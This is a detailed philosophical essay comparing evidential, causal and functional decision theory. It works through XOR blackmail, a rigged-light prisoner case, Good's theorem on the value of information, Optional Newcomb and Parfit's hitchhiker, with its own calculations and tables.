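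Eells designed the tickle defence for common causes, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it does not help the homeowner. This is clearest when the predictor is infallible. Once the letter has arrived, whether she has termites follows logically from whether she pays, so no fact about her motives can screen off the correlation. They say the only way to stop her from paying is to make her certain that she will refuse, but then she can no longer evaluate paying at all. They cite the philosopher James Joyce, who objects that EDT cannot claim to be the correct theory of rational choice if its agents do well only when someone else identifies the best act and convinces them that they will perform it.

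They also point out that a competent predictor who knows that someone follows EDT can exploit this flaw to take her money whenever he has a suitable piece of good news to sell her.

### A predictor who makes mistakes

The calculations below check whether the problem depends on the predictor being infallible. They are not from Yudkowsky and Soares, who leave the fallible version as an exercise and give no figures for it.

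Suppose he mispredicts 1% of homeowners, whatever they would do and whether or not they have termites, and that the prior probability of termites is 10%. Take 1,000 such houses, of which 100 have termites. If every owner would pay, he writes to 1 of the 100 infested houses, where he has wrongly predicted a refusal, and to 891 of the 900 sound ones. If every owner would refuse, he writes to 99 of the infested houses and 9 of the sound ones. So:

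P(termites given letter and pay) = 1 / 892 = 0.0011

P(termites given letter and refuse) = 99 / 108 = 0.917

An EDT agent expects to lose $2,121 if she pays (the $1,000 plus a 0.11% chance of the damage) and $916,667 if she refuses, so she pays. In general, she pays whenever the probability of termites given refusal exceeds the probability given payment by more than the demand divided by the damage, which here is 0.001.

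| Prior for termites | Expected loss given the letter, if she pays | Expected loss given the letter, if she refuses | Average cost of a policy of paying, judged before any letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $11,000 | $990,000 | $500 |
| 10% | $2,121 | $916,667 | $892 |
| 0.1% | $1,010 | $90,164 | $989 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $989 | $990 |

She pays if her prior probability of termites is between about 1 in 99,000 and about 99,999 in 100,000. Below that range she refuses, because even a refuser's letter is more likely to be the predictor's mistake than a sign of termites, and the remaining risk is not worth $1,000 to remove. She also refuses above that range, because even a payer's letter is then probably a mistake.

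The last column shows the average cost of the paying policy, judged before she knows whether a letter will come. A payer hands over $1,000 if she gets a letter, and with a termite prior of t, the probability of getting one is 0.99 − 0.98t. At a 10% prior that is 0.892, so the policy costs $892 on average. In each group of 1,000 houses, 100 have termites, but the payers send the predictor $892,000 in total and the refusers send him nothing. The average cost of paying is at least $10 at any prior.

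An FDT agent makes this second comparison. She supposes first that her decision function returns "pay" when it receives the letter, and then that it returns "refuse". The output affects how likely she is to see the letter, but not how likely she is to have termites, so she refuses at every prior. If she does receive a letter, it is a fairly reliable warning that her house has termites.

A CDT agent also refuses, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that her reasons are different. She holds that paying cannot affect the termites, so she gives them the same probability whether she pays or refuses, and refusing comes out $1,000 ahead. Suppose each agent has refused, does have termites, and is asked what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent replies that she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, so she imagines an infallible predictor making a mistake.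 The FDT agent replies that she would never have received the letter.

Soares and Fallenstein used different numbers, which make their version less robust. An automated stock trader gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor demands $100 million. If the predictor is perfect, EDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million. Judged beforehand, the policy of paying costs an average of $99.6 million in payments, while the scandal costs an average of only $600,000. But because the demand is two-thirds of the damage, EDT recommends paying only if doing so is much stronger evidence against the scandal than the termite version requires. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of a scandal given the message and a refusal is only 28%. Refusing then has an expected loss of about $43 million, so EDT recommends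 it over paying $100 million. For EDT to recommend paying, the predictor must be wrong less than about once in 500 predictions. The termite version requires far less accuracy because the demand is so small relative to the damage.

### Managing the news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Gallow describes the charge more exactly in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, saying that EDT favours acts that give the agent good news about the world even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. The homeowner who pays fits this description, because she is relieved but $1,000 poorer, and her house is unchanged.

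Isaacs and Levinstein locate the fault in one term of EDT's formula. Let K stand for a full description of everything that the agent's act does not influence, and let U(K, A) be the expected utility of act A if K is true. The two theories then assign these values to A:

- EDT: the sum, over every K, of P(K given A) × U(K, A)
- CDT: the sum, over every K, of P(K) × U(K, A)

The EDT agent lets the probability of things she cannot influence vary with her act. FDT's formula has the same shape as CDT's, but K covers only what does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem the prediction does depend on that output, so the FDT agent takes one box without managing the news. One-boxing therefore does not show that a theory manages the news, and Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that Lewis was right about EDT but picked the wrong example to show it.

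They wanted a case where EDT gives a plainly foolish answer and its rivals do not. They think XOR blackmail qualifies, but they offer another case that they consider stronger because it has no exotic predictor and the agent pays to tamper with the signal itself.

### The rigged light

A criminal organisation has abducted John. His captors toss a fair coin where he cannot see it. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed; if it lands tails, they will torture him. First they put him in a cell with a lamp for two rounds. In each round, if the coin landed heads, the lamp flashes green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it landed tails, these probabilities are reversed.

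When the lamp flashes green, John has nothing to decide. When it flashes red, his captors offer to rig it for $1 so that it will flash red in any later round. If he pays in the second round, he only loses the dollar. They then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he will decide the same way whenever he sees a red light. He now sees one and does not know which round he is in. He cares a little about money and very much about avoiding torture.

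If he does not pay, his credence in tails is 0.9. If he pays, the lamp cannot flash red and then green, so the sequence must be red-red or green-red. In a red-red sequence, only the first flash is evidence, because he has rigged the second, and his credence in tails is again 0.9. In a green-red sequence, the two flashes cancel out, and his credence is 0.5. Unless he is certain that this is the first round, his credence if he pays is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9. By his own estimate, torture is less likely if he pays, so EDT recommends paying.

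### What a red light is evidence of

This argument relies on a disputed assumption about evidence. Uncentred propositions, such as "the coin landed tails", describe the world without mentioning the agent's place in it. Others, such as "this is the second round", specify where in the world she is. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which the philosopher Michael Titelbaum named and criticised, only uncentred evidence should change an agent's credence in an uncentred proposition.

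An agent who accepts the thesis treats "I see red now" as evidence only that she sees red at some point. If John reasons this way, paying brings him no good news. He can pay only after a red flash, so paying may add a second red flash but cannot affect whether there is at least one. Whatever his policy, the probability of at least one red flash is 0.59, and the probability of tails together with at least one red flash is 0.495. His credence in tails is therefore 0.495 / 0.59, or about 0.84, whether he pays or not, so he keeps his dollar even under EDT.

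Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject the thesis, and they describe a variant of the case that makes it look odd. In the variant, each green flash is replaced with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is now certain to see both colours however the coin landed. If all he learns is that he sees each colour at some point, he learns nothing about the coin, although one sequence is nine times as likely after heads and the other nine times as likely after tails. Under a related rule, minimal-reference-class self-sampling (minimal SSA), an agent uses her evidence only to rule out worlds in which nobody has it. The thesis does have defenders, so a case against EDT is stronger if it does not depend on the thesis being false.

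Isaacs and Levinstein therefore use a device of Titelbaum's to change the case so that John never has the same experience twice. The captors toss a second fair coin. If it lands heads, the first light is bright and the second dim; if it lands tails, the order is reversed. Suppose John sees a dim red light. Only one light can be dim, so he has learned the uncentred fact that the dim light is red, and he can conditionalise on it in the ordinary way whichever side of the dispute he takes.

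The calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 2,000 prisoners in John's position, half of whom the captors will torture.

| | See a dim red light and will be tortured | See a dim red light and will go free | P(torture given dim red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 900 | 100 | 0.900 |
| Everybody pays | 945 | 145 | 0.867 |

When everybody pays, 90 more prisoners see a dim red light. Their first light was bright and red, and their second would have been green if they had not rigged the lamp. Half of them face torture, so adding them to the original 1,000 lowers the proportion facing torture from 0.9 to 0.867, the two probabilities that Isaacs and Levinstein derive. The difference is about 3.3 percentage points and John pays at most $2, so an EDT agent pays if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

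John's choice about the dim light cannot change that light. Paying is good news only because it shows that he would also have paid if the bright light had come first and been red. In principle, he might treat dim and bright lights differently. Seeing a dim red light would leave him at 0.9 if he paid only for dim lights, and put him at 0.867 if he paid only for bright ones, in which case he could also keep his dollar now. Isaacs and Levinstein state, without showing the calculations, that he would rather pay for every red light than follow either of these mixed policies. On their own numbers this is wrong, because when John sees a dim light, paying only for bright ones is equally good news and saves him the dollar. The mistake does not affect their original case, in which John is certain that he treats all red lights alike, but it shows that the argument depends on this certainty, or something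 close to it.

### Judging the choice before the light

Before he has seen any light, John has nothing to gain from a policy of paying. The coin has already landed, the payments affect only the lamp, and 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners face torture whatever they all do. Paying costs $1.09 per prisoner on average, because a prisoner who pays sees an average of 1.09 red lights and spends a dollar on each. An EDT agent choosing a policy at this point would choose not to pay.

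Isaacs and Levinstein use the argument from riches, which favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, against EDT. Payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers and are poorer. They do better only on the number of cases of torture per red light, which they lower by producing more red lights.

They compare John to a migraine sufferer whose clinic warns her the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the clinic will also send her random false alarms. A warning would then be less upsetting, since it might well be false, but she would have just as many migraines. EDT does not recommend paying the fee if she decides before any warning arrives. But suppose a warning arrives and she cannot remember whether she paid. She would be glad to learn that she had, so if paying again is a sign that she paid before, EDT can recommend paying again.

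Defenders of EDT can try the same argument on the homeowner, but the result depends on which people are counted. Among people who hold a letter, payers lose $2,121 on average and refusers lose $916,667. Among all homeowners, refusers are $892 better off. A person's policy affects whether she is in the first group but not whether she is in the second, which is a reason to prefer the second comparison. A similar group in John's case is the prisoners who see at least one red light. Paying doesn't affect whether a prisoner is in this group, and the captors torture 84% of both the payers and the non-payers in it.

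According to Isaacs and Levinstein, John should keep his money under both CDT and FDT. He cannot cause the coin to have landed differently, and how it landed does not depend on his decision procedure in any other way. Whichever way it landed, he is a dollar or two better off if he refuses.

For FDT, however, this answer depends on how the agent combines her supposition with her evidence. If the homeowner first supposes that her function returns "pay" or "refuse" and then conditions on having received the letter, she gets the same probabilities as under EDT, a 0.1% chance of termites if she pays and 92% if she refuses. She therefore pays, despite having intervened on her decision function. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it avoids this because the agent never conditions on the letter. In Isaacs and Levinstein's formula she may update first, but she then gives termites the same probability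 whether she pays or refuses, so she also refuses. An EDT agent who uses her prior to choose a policy refuses too, without intervening on anything. In both cases, then, an agent can avoid EDT's answer without FDT's special notion of dependence, either by evaluating policies before the evidence arrives or by holding fixed what her choice cannot affect.

### How evidentialists reply

Arif Ahmed accepts much of this description but denies that it is a criticism. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, he lists among the theory's distinctive features that it recommends options that signal good news without causing it, and options that "scramble their own signals of bad news". He finds both defensible. He thinks an agent's decision-making is as open to outside influence as her digestion, and that only EDT fully takes this into account, because it does not treat her choice as an intervention from outside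 the world. Paying to rig the lamp is close to a textbook case of scrambling a signal, so he and his critics agree that EDT recommends it but disagree about whether it is foolish.

He also disputes the word "ostrich-like". Isaacs and Levinstein report his point that every standard theory is ostrich-like in some senses of the word, while not even EDT is in others. He prefers to keep it for a theory that would tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that made them think everything was wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, since taking it would not be evidence that anything was wonderful. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and do not insist on the word. They object to EDT because it tells John to pay, and they think he should not.

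A second reply is to add Jeffrey's ratification requirement, under which an act must still look best once the agent has decided on it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this would probably change EDT's verdict on John. If he has already learned all he can about the other round from deciding to pay, handing over the dollar gives him no further good news. They reject the requirement on other grounds, chiefly that it sometimes forbids every available act.

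Which choice is ratifiable for the homeowner depends on what the predictor forecasts. If he forecasts her decision and ignores any later change of mind, then once she has decided to pay, a letter means that the house is almost certainly sound, and she can back out and save $1,000. Only refusing is then ratifiable. If he forecasts her final act, backing out would mean that the house almost certainly has termites, so only paying is ratifiable. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratification cannot save her, they must be assuming the second kind of predictor.

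One might also object that intuitions about cases with erased memories and near-perfect predictors can't be trusted. Some philosophers regard memory loss itself as a failure of rationality. For them, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest giving John a twin, with both men sure that they will choose alike, which raises the same issues without any forgetting. The only predictor in the case is John, who predicts that he will respond to the same situation in the same way, as people often do.

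Isaacs and Levinstein add that the tickle defence cannot help John, because what matters is what he chooses, not what he feels beforehand. This is right if he is certain that his choices match. They also say that the case still works if he is less than certain, but Eells's argument is stronger there than they allow. If John knew his motives so well that he could learn nothing more from his choice in this round about his choice in the other, paying would no longer be good news.

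The homeowner could also hold the termites fixed, as an EDT agent can hold the lesion fixed in the smoking case. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test of this kind. To apply it to the letter, she supposes first that she has termites and then that she does not. Paying loses her $1,000 either way, so she refuses. Like the tickle defence, the test counts against one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay on combining EDT with evidence about one's own place in the world, gives a more direct reply: a loss judged ex ante is irrelevant to an agent who is no longer in that position. If she can bind herself in advance, she should, and EDT tells her to. Before any letter arrives, the homeowner with a 10% prior would pay up to $892 to bind herself to refuse. If she never had that chance, then once she has the letter she should decide with the beliefs she has now,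 since the worlds where it never came are not actual. According to the essay, this is not inconsistent, because EDT ranks only the acts available at the time. Critics will count it as a fault that the homeowner makes a payment she would earlier have paid to avoid.

EDT agents will also sometimes pay not to learn something, because they expect the information to lead them to a choice they now regard as worse. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's payment, since the fee at least changes what the agent will do later. What the lamp shows affects none of John's later decisions except whether to pay again.

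## Why evidential decision theory can pay to avoid information

A homeowner who follows EDT would be better off if the termite letter never reached her. If her prior for termites is 10%, she would pay up to $892 beforehand to have it destroyed unread. This is odd because free information should help her choose, and if it doesn't, she can presumably ignore it.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another early version in Hosiasson's 1931 paper.

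Suppose an agent can choose an act now, or first learn the answer to a question and then choose. Let P(e) be her prior probability for the answer e, and U(A given e) the expected utility of act A once she has learned e. Her two options are worth:

- Choose now: the highest value, over all acts A, of the sum over every e of P(e) × U(A given e)
- Learn first: the sum over every e of P(e) × the highest value, over all acts A, of U(A given e)

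If she chooses now, she must perform the same act whatever the answer. If she learns first, she can pick the best act for each answer, so she cannot expect to do worse. She expects to do better if some answer she thinks possible would make her reject the act she would choose now. For example, the traveller deciding between the bridge and the ferry expects 75 without the radio and 85.5 with it, so the radio is worth 10.5 to her.

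The proof assumes that learning costs nothing, that the agent will update by conditionalisation and then maximise expected utility, and that learning the answer does not affect how well her acts turn out. It also assumes Savage's framework, in which the probability of a state does not vary with the act. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to evidence that leaves her uncertain what she has learned. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions to find out why.

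An EDT agent violates the last assumption. When she evaluates an act A without knowing the answer, she weights each answer e by P(e given A), not by P(e). The weights can differ from one act to another, so an act can be better under every answer and still be worse overall. In Newcomb's problem, for example, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whether the opaque box is full or empty, but she gives "full" a weight of 0.99 when she considers taking one box and 0.01 when she considers taking both.

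The theorem still holds for an EDT agent if neither her act nor her decision to learn is evidence about the answer, because the weights are then the same for every act. For example, she has as much reason as anyone else to listen to the traffic news.

### Paying not to look

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She then takes one box or both. The predictor has already forecast whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take, but he filled the opaque box only if he expected her to take one box.

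They do not say how accurate the predictor is. Suppose he correctly predicts how many boxes she takes 99% of the time, whether or not she looks. An EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and she expects the predictor to have foreseen this. Apart from the fee, her expected payoffs are the same as in the ordinary problem: $11,000 if she looks and takes both boxes, and $990,000 minus the fee if she pays not to look and takes one.

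She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look. She would pay less if the predictor were less accurate, up to $199,000 if he were right 60% of the time and up to $19,000 at 51%. At 50.05% she would pay nothing, and below that she would take both boxes even without looking.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, formalise a similar case in which looking is optional and neither choice carries a fee. They point out that there are two natural ways to apply EDT to a series of decisions. The agent can treat her whole plan as evidence about the box, or only the act she is about to perform. With a 1% error rate and an even chance, to begin with, that the box is full, they get these values:

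| Plan | Whole plan counts as evidence | Only the next act counts |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box whatever she sees | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The agent avoids looking on both versions, but she would pay up to $979,000 to do so on one and only $489,000 on the other. The lower figure is hard to defend because it requires her to think, when she decides whether to look, that the box is as likely to be full as empty. Yet she can foresee that she will take both boxes after looking, and people who take both boxes usually find it empty.

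If her whole plan counts, looking and then taking one box is worth as much as not looking. Everitt and colleagues exclude this plan because she would not carry it out. Once she has seen what is in the boxes, she will prefer to take both. She pays not to look only because she can't rely on herself to ignore what she sees. A CDT agent takes both boxes either way, so she does not care whether she looks.

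### Whether the payment is a mistake

Isaacs and Levinstein accept that Optional Newcomb may be a problem for EDT, but they think their own case, in which John pays to rig a lamp, is worse. The agent in Optional Newcomb at least gets something for her money. She wants to take one box, but she foresees that she will take both if she looks. She would rather commit to taking one box for free, but she can't, so she pays to avoid looking and so stop her later self from making a choice she now thinks is worse.

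Whether this is a good excuse depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem. If the agent should take one box when she cannot see inside and both when she can, paying the fee is sensible. Two-boxers will think she has made things worse, because she gives up as much as $979,000 and then forgoes another $1,000 by taking one box, although the million was either there or not before she paid. But they already reject EDT for taking one box, so the case gives them little new evidence against it. Someone who thinks she should take one box even after looking will say that her mistake is that she would then take both, and that paying is a reasonable response to it.

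The payment also differs from ordinary self-control. Someone who locks her phone away before an exam expects to be tempted, but the EDT agent's later self will have the same desires, reason just as well, and know more. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) compares such a self to a friend who starts with the same utilities and credences as you and then learns something extra. The friend can't tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you what to do. Arntzenius thinks that you should surely follow his advice, and that a better-informed future self deserves the same trust.

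He turns this into a principle called Weak Desire Reflection. If an agent will change only by conditionalising on new evidence, the value she gives an option now must equal the average value she expects to give it later. EDT violates this principle. In his example, one box holds $1, the other holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Before seeing the contents, Mary values taking only the uncertain box at $9 and taking both at $2. She knows that after seeing them she will value taking both at $1 more than taking only the uncertain box. If she thinks that box is equally likely to be full or empty, she expects her later values to average $5 for taking it alone and $6 for taking both. Under CDT, she values the options at $5 and $6 from the start, which satisfies the principle.

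An evidentialist can reply that the friend's advice is predictable. He will recommend both boxes whatever he has seen, like the well-wisher in the usual argument for two-boxing, and people who follow that advice mostly find the uncertain box empty. Even so, one-boxers need not reject the principle, because they can satisfy it by valuing the options the same way after looking as before. An EDT agent cannot do this because she updates on what she sees.

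### Announcements about a bet

Arntzenius has another case in which true information makes an EDT agent poorer, and this one does not involve a box that somebody has already filled. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. For each game she has to choose one of two bets:

- Yankees: she gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't, for an average gain of $0.70
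- Red Sox: she gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't, for an average loss of $0.70

Without further information, she would bet on the Yankees. Before each bet, someone who can perfectly predict both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose it. If he says she will win, she expects to gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. If he says she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. She therefore bets on the Red Sox either way, and loses an average of $0.70 per game. Arntzenius remarks that she would have done much better to ignore the announcements. By her own prior, she should be willing to pay up to $1.40 per game not to hear them.

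The announcement works like the termite letter. Its content depends on both her bet and the result of the game, so once she has heard it, her bet becomes evidence about who will win. A CDT agent who treats the result of the game as the state keeps backing the Yankees, though Arntzenius has to assume that the agent has no credences about which bet he will choose. If the agent were sure that he would back the Yankees and heard that he would lose, he could infer that the Red Sox would win, and would want to switch.

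Arntzenius offers the case as a reply to the argument from riches, since the causalist predictably does better in it. Ahmed and Price (2010), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, respond that the example is "subtly incoherent" in a way that undermines its force against EDT. For some bettors, the predictor cannot always make a true announcement. Suppose a bettor backs the Yankees when told she will win and the Red Sox when told she will lose. On a day when the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would be false. But this problem does not arise for someone who always backs the same team, and Arntzenius only needs to compare someone who always backs the Red Sox with someone who always backs the Yankees.

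Isaacs and Levinstein also find it odd that the case includes predictions about whether bets will win and that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies. They refer to Ahmed and Price for an extended critique on both points. A defender of EDT might develop the complaint about the long run by comparing only bets that follow the same announcement. Among those, people who back the Red Sox always do $1 better. They lose money overall only because they hear bad announcements on 90% of days instead of 10%.

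Two-boxers defend themselves in the same way, by pointing out that among people who face a full box, those who take both boxes leave with more. The evidentialist can reply that Mary has heard the announcement, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem does not know what is in the box. This distinction is principled, but it does not help Mary before the announcements begin, when she can already see that listening will cost her money.

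### Information under functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares use the value of information to argue against EDT. They say that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, but that functional decision theorists never assign negative expected value to information, because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act.

Their example needs a small correction. In their transparent problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a full box, and a blindfold does not change what an EDT agent would have done without it. An EDT agent has a reason to buy a blindfold only if the predictor forecasts what she will actually do, as in Optional Newcomb.

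The argument for FDT's advantage is simple if the agent chooses a policy. After looking, she can still do anything she could have done without looking, because she can adopt a policy of performing the same act whatever she sees. Looking only adds to her available policies, so her best policy is at least as good as it would be without looking. In Optional Newcomb, she can look and take one box whatever she sees. This is worth $990,000, the same as not looking, so she will not pay even $1 to avoid the information.

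She has to keep to this policy even if she sees an empty box, which happens 1% of the time and leaves her with nothing. Everitt and colleagues assign a value of only $500,500 to the policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty. Either forecast would come true under that policy, so she can't infer from the predictor's accuracy which one he made. In Yudkowsky and Soares's transparent problem, the forecast concerns only what she would do on seeing a full box, so she can safely take both when the box is empty. Looking then raises her expected payoff from $990,000 to $990,010.

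This argument requires only that the agent rank policies with her prior and then follow the best one. It does not use FDT's idea of intervening on a decision function, so an EDT agent who chose this way would not pay to avoid looking either. The essay *Can you control the past?* suggests that attractive versions of EDT may need something close to this way of choosing. But an updateful FDT agent would foresee taking both boxes after looking and pay up to $979,000 not to look, as an ordinary EDT agent would. In Optional Newcomb, then, FDT does better than EDT because the FDT agent does not update.

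The argument also assumes that nobody reacts to the fact that she looked. Suppose the predictor has noticed that people who look nearly always take both boxes, so he no longer bothers to forecast how many boxes anyone will take. He forecasts only whether the agent will look, with 99% accuracy, and fills the opaque box if he expects that she won't. An FDT agent may be firmly resolved to ignore what she sees, but this does not help her, because he is not modelling that part of her decision procedure. Since the number of boxes she takes no longer matters to him, she takes both:

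- Don't look: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000
- Look: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She would pay up to $980,000 not to look. An EDT agent would pay the same, but a CDT agent would pay nothing because the box is already full or empty. The earlier argument fails here because looking and then ignoring what she saw no longer has the same result as not looking.

A defender of FDT can reply that this information is not free, and Good's theorem has a similar restriction. But the restriction has to be wider for an FDT agent than for a CDT agent. For FDT, information is free only if nothing the agent cares about depends on whether her decision function returns "look", either through earlier forecasts of her looking or through later reactions to it. Under that condition, information never has negative value for an FDT agent who chooses policies. Yudkowsky and Soares would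 probably accept the exception, since they say they would plausibly endorse self-blinding if it were important for getting more utility.

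## How functional decision theory treats the prior and the evidence

An FDT agent can look inside a box and still act as she would have planned to before looking, because her observations enter her calculations in an unusual place. The formulas that Yudkowsky and Soares give for the three theories show where. In each, the agent performs whichever act a maximises the expected value of V, the utility of the outcome:

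- EDT: E(V given Obs = x and Act = a)
- CDT: E(V given Obs = x and do(Act = a))
- FDT: E(V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The word "do" marks an intervention, not ordinary conditioning. Under EDT and CDT, the agent conditions on the observation x, so she uses updated probabilities. Under FDT, x is an input to the function. It determines which of the function's outputs she is choosing, but she never conditions on it.

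### The three inputs

The agent's prior, P, covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones. For example, it has a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336, and another for what FDT returns when it runs on P, G and x. The second variable looks circular because it describes the calculation the agent is in the middle of. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent can name a quantity without knowing its value, and that a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself.

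G is a graph of what depends on what. In a CDT agent's graph, every arrow stands for causation. An FDT agent's graph also has arrows for subjunctive dependence, which run from a mathematical fact to the physical systems whose behaviour depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend causally on the calculator, and they would also be different if the sum had a different answer. But if humans and aliens independently discovered arithmetic and built calculators on different sides of the universe, both displays could still depend on the same sum.

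The agent intervenes with the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal graphs. She sets a variable to some value, recalculates every variable that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and leaves the rest of P unchanged. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act. An FDT agent uses a version called the logical do-operator, which sets the variable for her function's output, so her supposition changes both her own act and any forecast that depends on the same output.

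The third input, x, is what she has observed. If she observes y instead, she intervenes on a different variable, FDT(P, G, y), but P stays the same. She therefore still uses her prior after observing the evidence.

In ordinary cases, this doesn't change what she does. The traveller who hears a radio warning about a bridge takes the ferry whether or not she updates on the warning, because how she responds to warnings doesn't affect how often she hears them or what happens on days without one.

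Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print an FDT formula that conditions on the box being full when they work through Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. This could mislead a reader, because the sum that follows includes the possibility that the predictor made a mistake and left the box empty, so they are not conditioning on what the agent sees.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which the difference matters. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He cannot enforce the agreement, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she has arrived in the city, should she pay?

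An EDT agent conditions on having arrived. Given that, she loses $1,000 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, so she refuses. A CDT agent refuses too, because paying can no longer affect whether she is rescued. Either agent could have foreseen this in the desert, so neither could honestly have promised to pay, and the driver would probably have left her there.

An FDT agent takes these steps:

1. Her observation is "in the city", so she intervenes on the variable for what her function returns in the city.
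2. In her graph, one arrow runs from this variable to what she does at the cash machine. Another runs to the driver's judgement of her promise, since what she can honestly promise depends on what she would do. A further arrow runs from his judgement to whether he rescues her.
3. She supposes that the function returns "pay". The driver then rescues her with probability 0.99, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
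4. She supposes that it returns "refuse". The driver then rescues her with probability 0.01, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
5. She pays.

She would pay as long as the driver was right more than about 50.03% of the time, assuming he judges honest and dishonest promises equally well.

The sum in step 4 assigns a 99% chance of dying in the desert to someone who is standing in a city and knows it. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish her beliefs from the hypothetical scenarios she builds from them in order to choose, and they compare the scenarios to notes on scratch paper. As for whether she should update on what she has seen, they say that she does respond to it, by changing the variable she intervenes on. She also allows for the possibility that she would have observed something else if her act had been different.

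Oddly, this means that in step 4 she evaluates refusing almost entirely by what happens when she never gets the chance to refuse. Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, made a similar point about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He argued that FDT cannot be evaluating an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, because in some cases it considers only scenarios in which she doesn't. He recommended that they instead describe the agent as supposing a fact about FDT's output, which is what their formula expresses.

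### Cutting links and forgetting observations

The logical do-operator in the formula can be interpreted in more than one way. Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (March 2026) sets out the possibilities using a version of the hitchhiker problem in which being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1.

Hebbar begins with the ordinary do-operator. A variable is downstream of the agent's choice if following the arrows from the choice leads to it. A CDT agent has not yet observed anything downstream, because it all lies in the future, but an FDT agent may have. Whether the driver rescued her is downstream of what her function returns in the city, and she already knows the answer. Hebbar therefore has four options, depending on whether she keeps or forgets this knowledge when she supposes a different output, and whether she cuts the links that lead into her choice, as she would under CDT.

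| | Links into her choice | Observations downstream of her choice | Pays the driver? | Pays for the termite letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | cuts | keeps | no | yes |
| Option 2 | cuts | forgets | yes | no |
| Option 3 | leaves | keeps | no | yes |
| Option 4 | leaves | forgets | yes | no |

Option 3 is EDT, since she only conditions on her choice. She knows that she is in the city, so paying is worth 999 and refusing 1,000. Option 1 gives the same two numbers, because cutting the links into her choice does not make her forget where she is. Under options 2 and 4, she forgets that the driver rescued her. Paying is then worth 999 and refusing 0, so she pays.

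The last column applies the same operations to the termite letter, which depends on both the termites and the output of the homeowner's function. If she keeps the letter in mind, her output is evidence about termites, and she pays. Cutting the links into her choice doesn't change this, because none of them comes from the termites. If she forgets the letter, the probability of termites returns to its prior value whichever output she supposes, and she refuses to pay.

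So in both cases, forgetting changes the agent's choice and cutting makes no difference. Cutting matters when a common cause influences both her choice and the outcome. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box if the agent has a gene that inclines people to take one box. She has not observed whether she has the gene, so she has nothing to forget. If she leaves the link from the gene to her choice in place, as in option 4, taking one box is evidence that she has the gene and that the box is full, so she takes one. Under option 2, she cuts the link and takes both.

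In Hebbar's own example, an agent finds a proof very early in life, before she has ever thought about updatelessness, that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect whether she dies, even through logical dependence. She burns it under option 4 and keeps it under option 2, and Hebbar thinks it is unclear which option is better. He also doubts that the case could arise for an agent who never updates on observations, since she couldn't learn this from a reliable predictor's letter. The recipe at the end of his post follows option 2, with a footnote that allows option 4.

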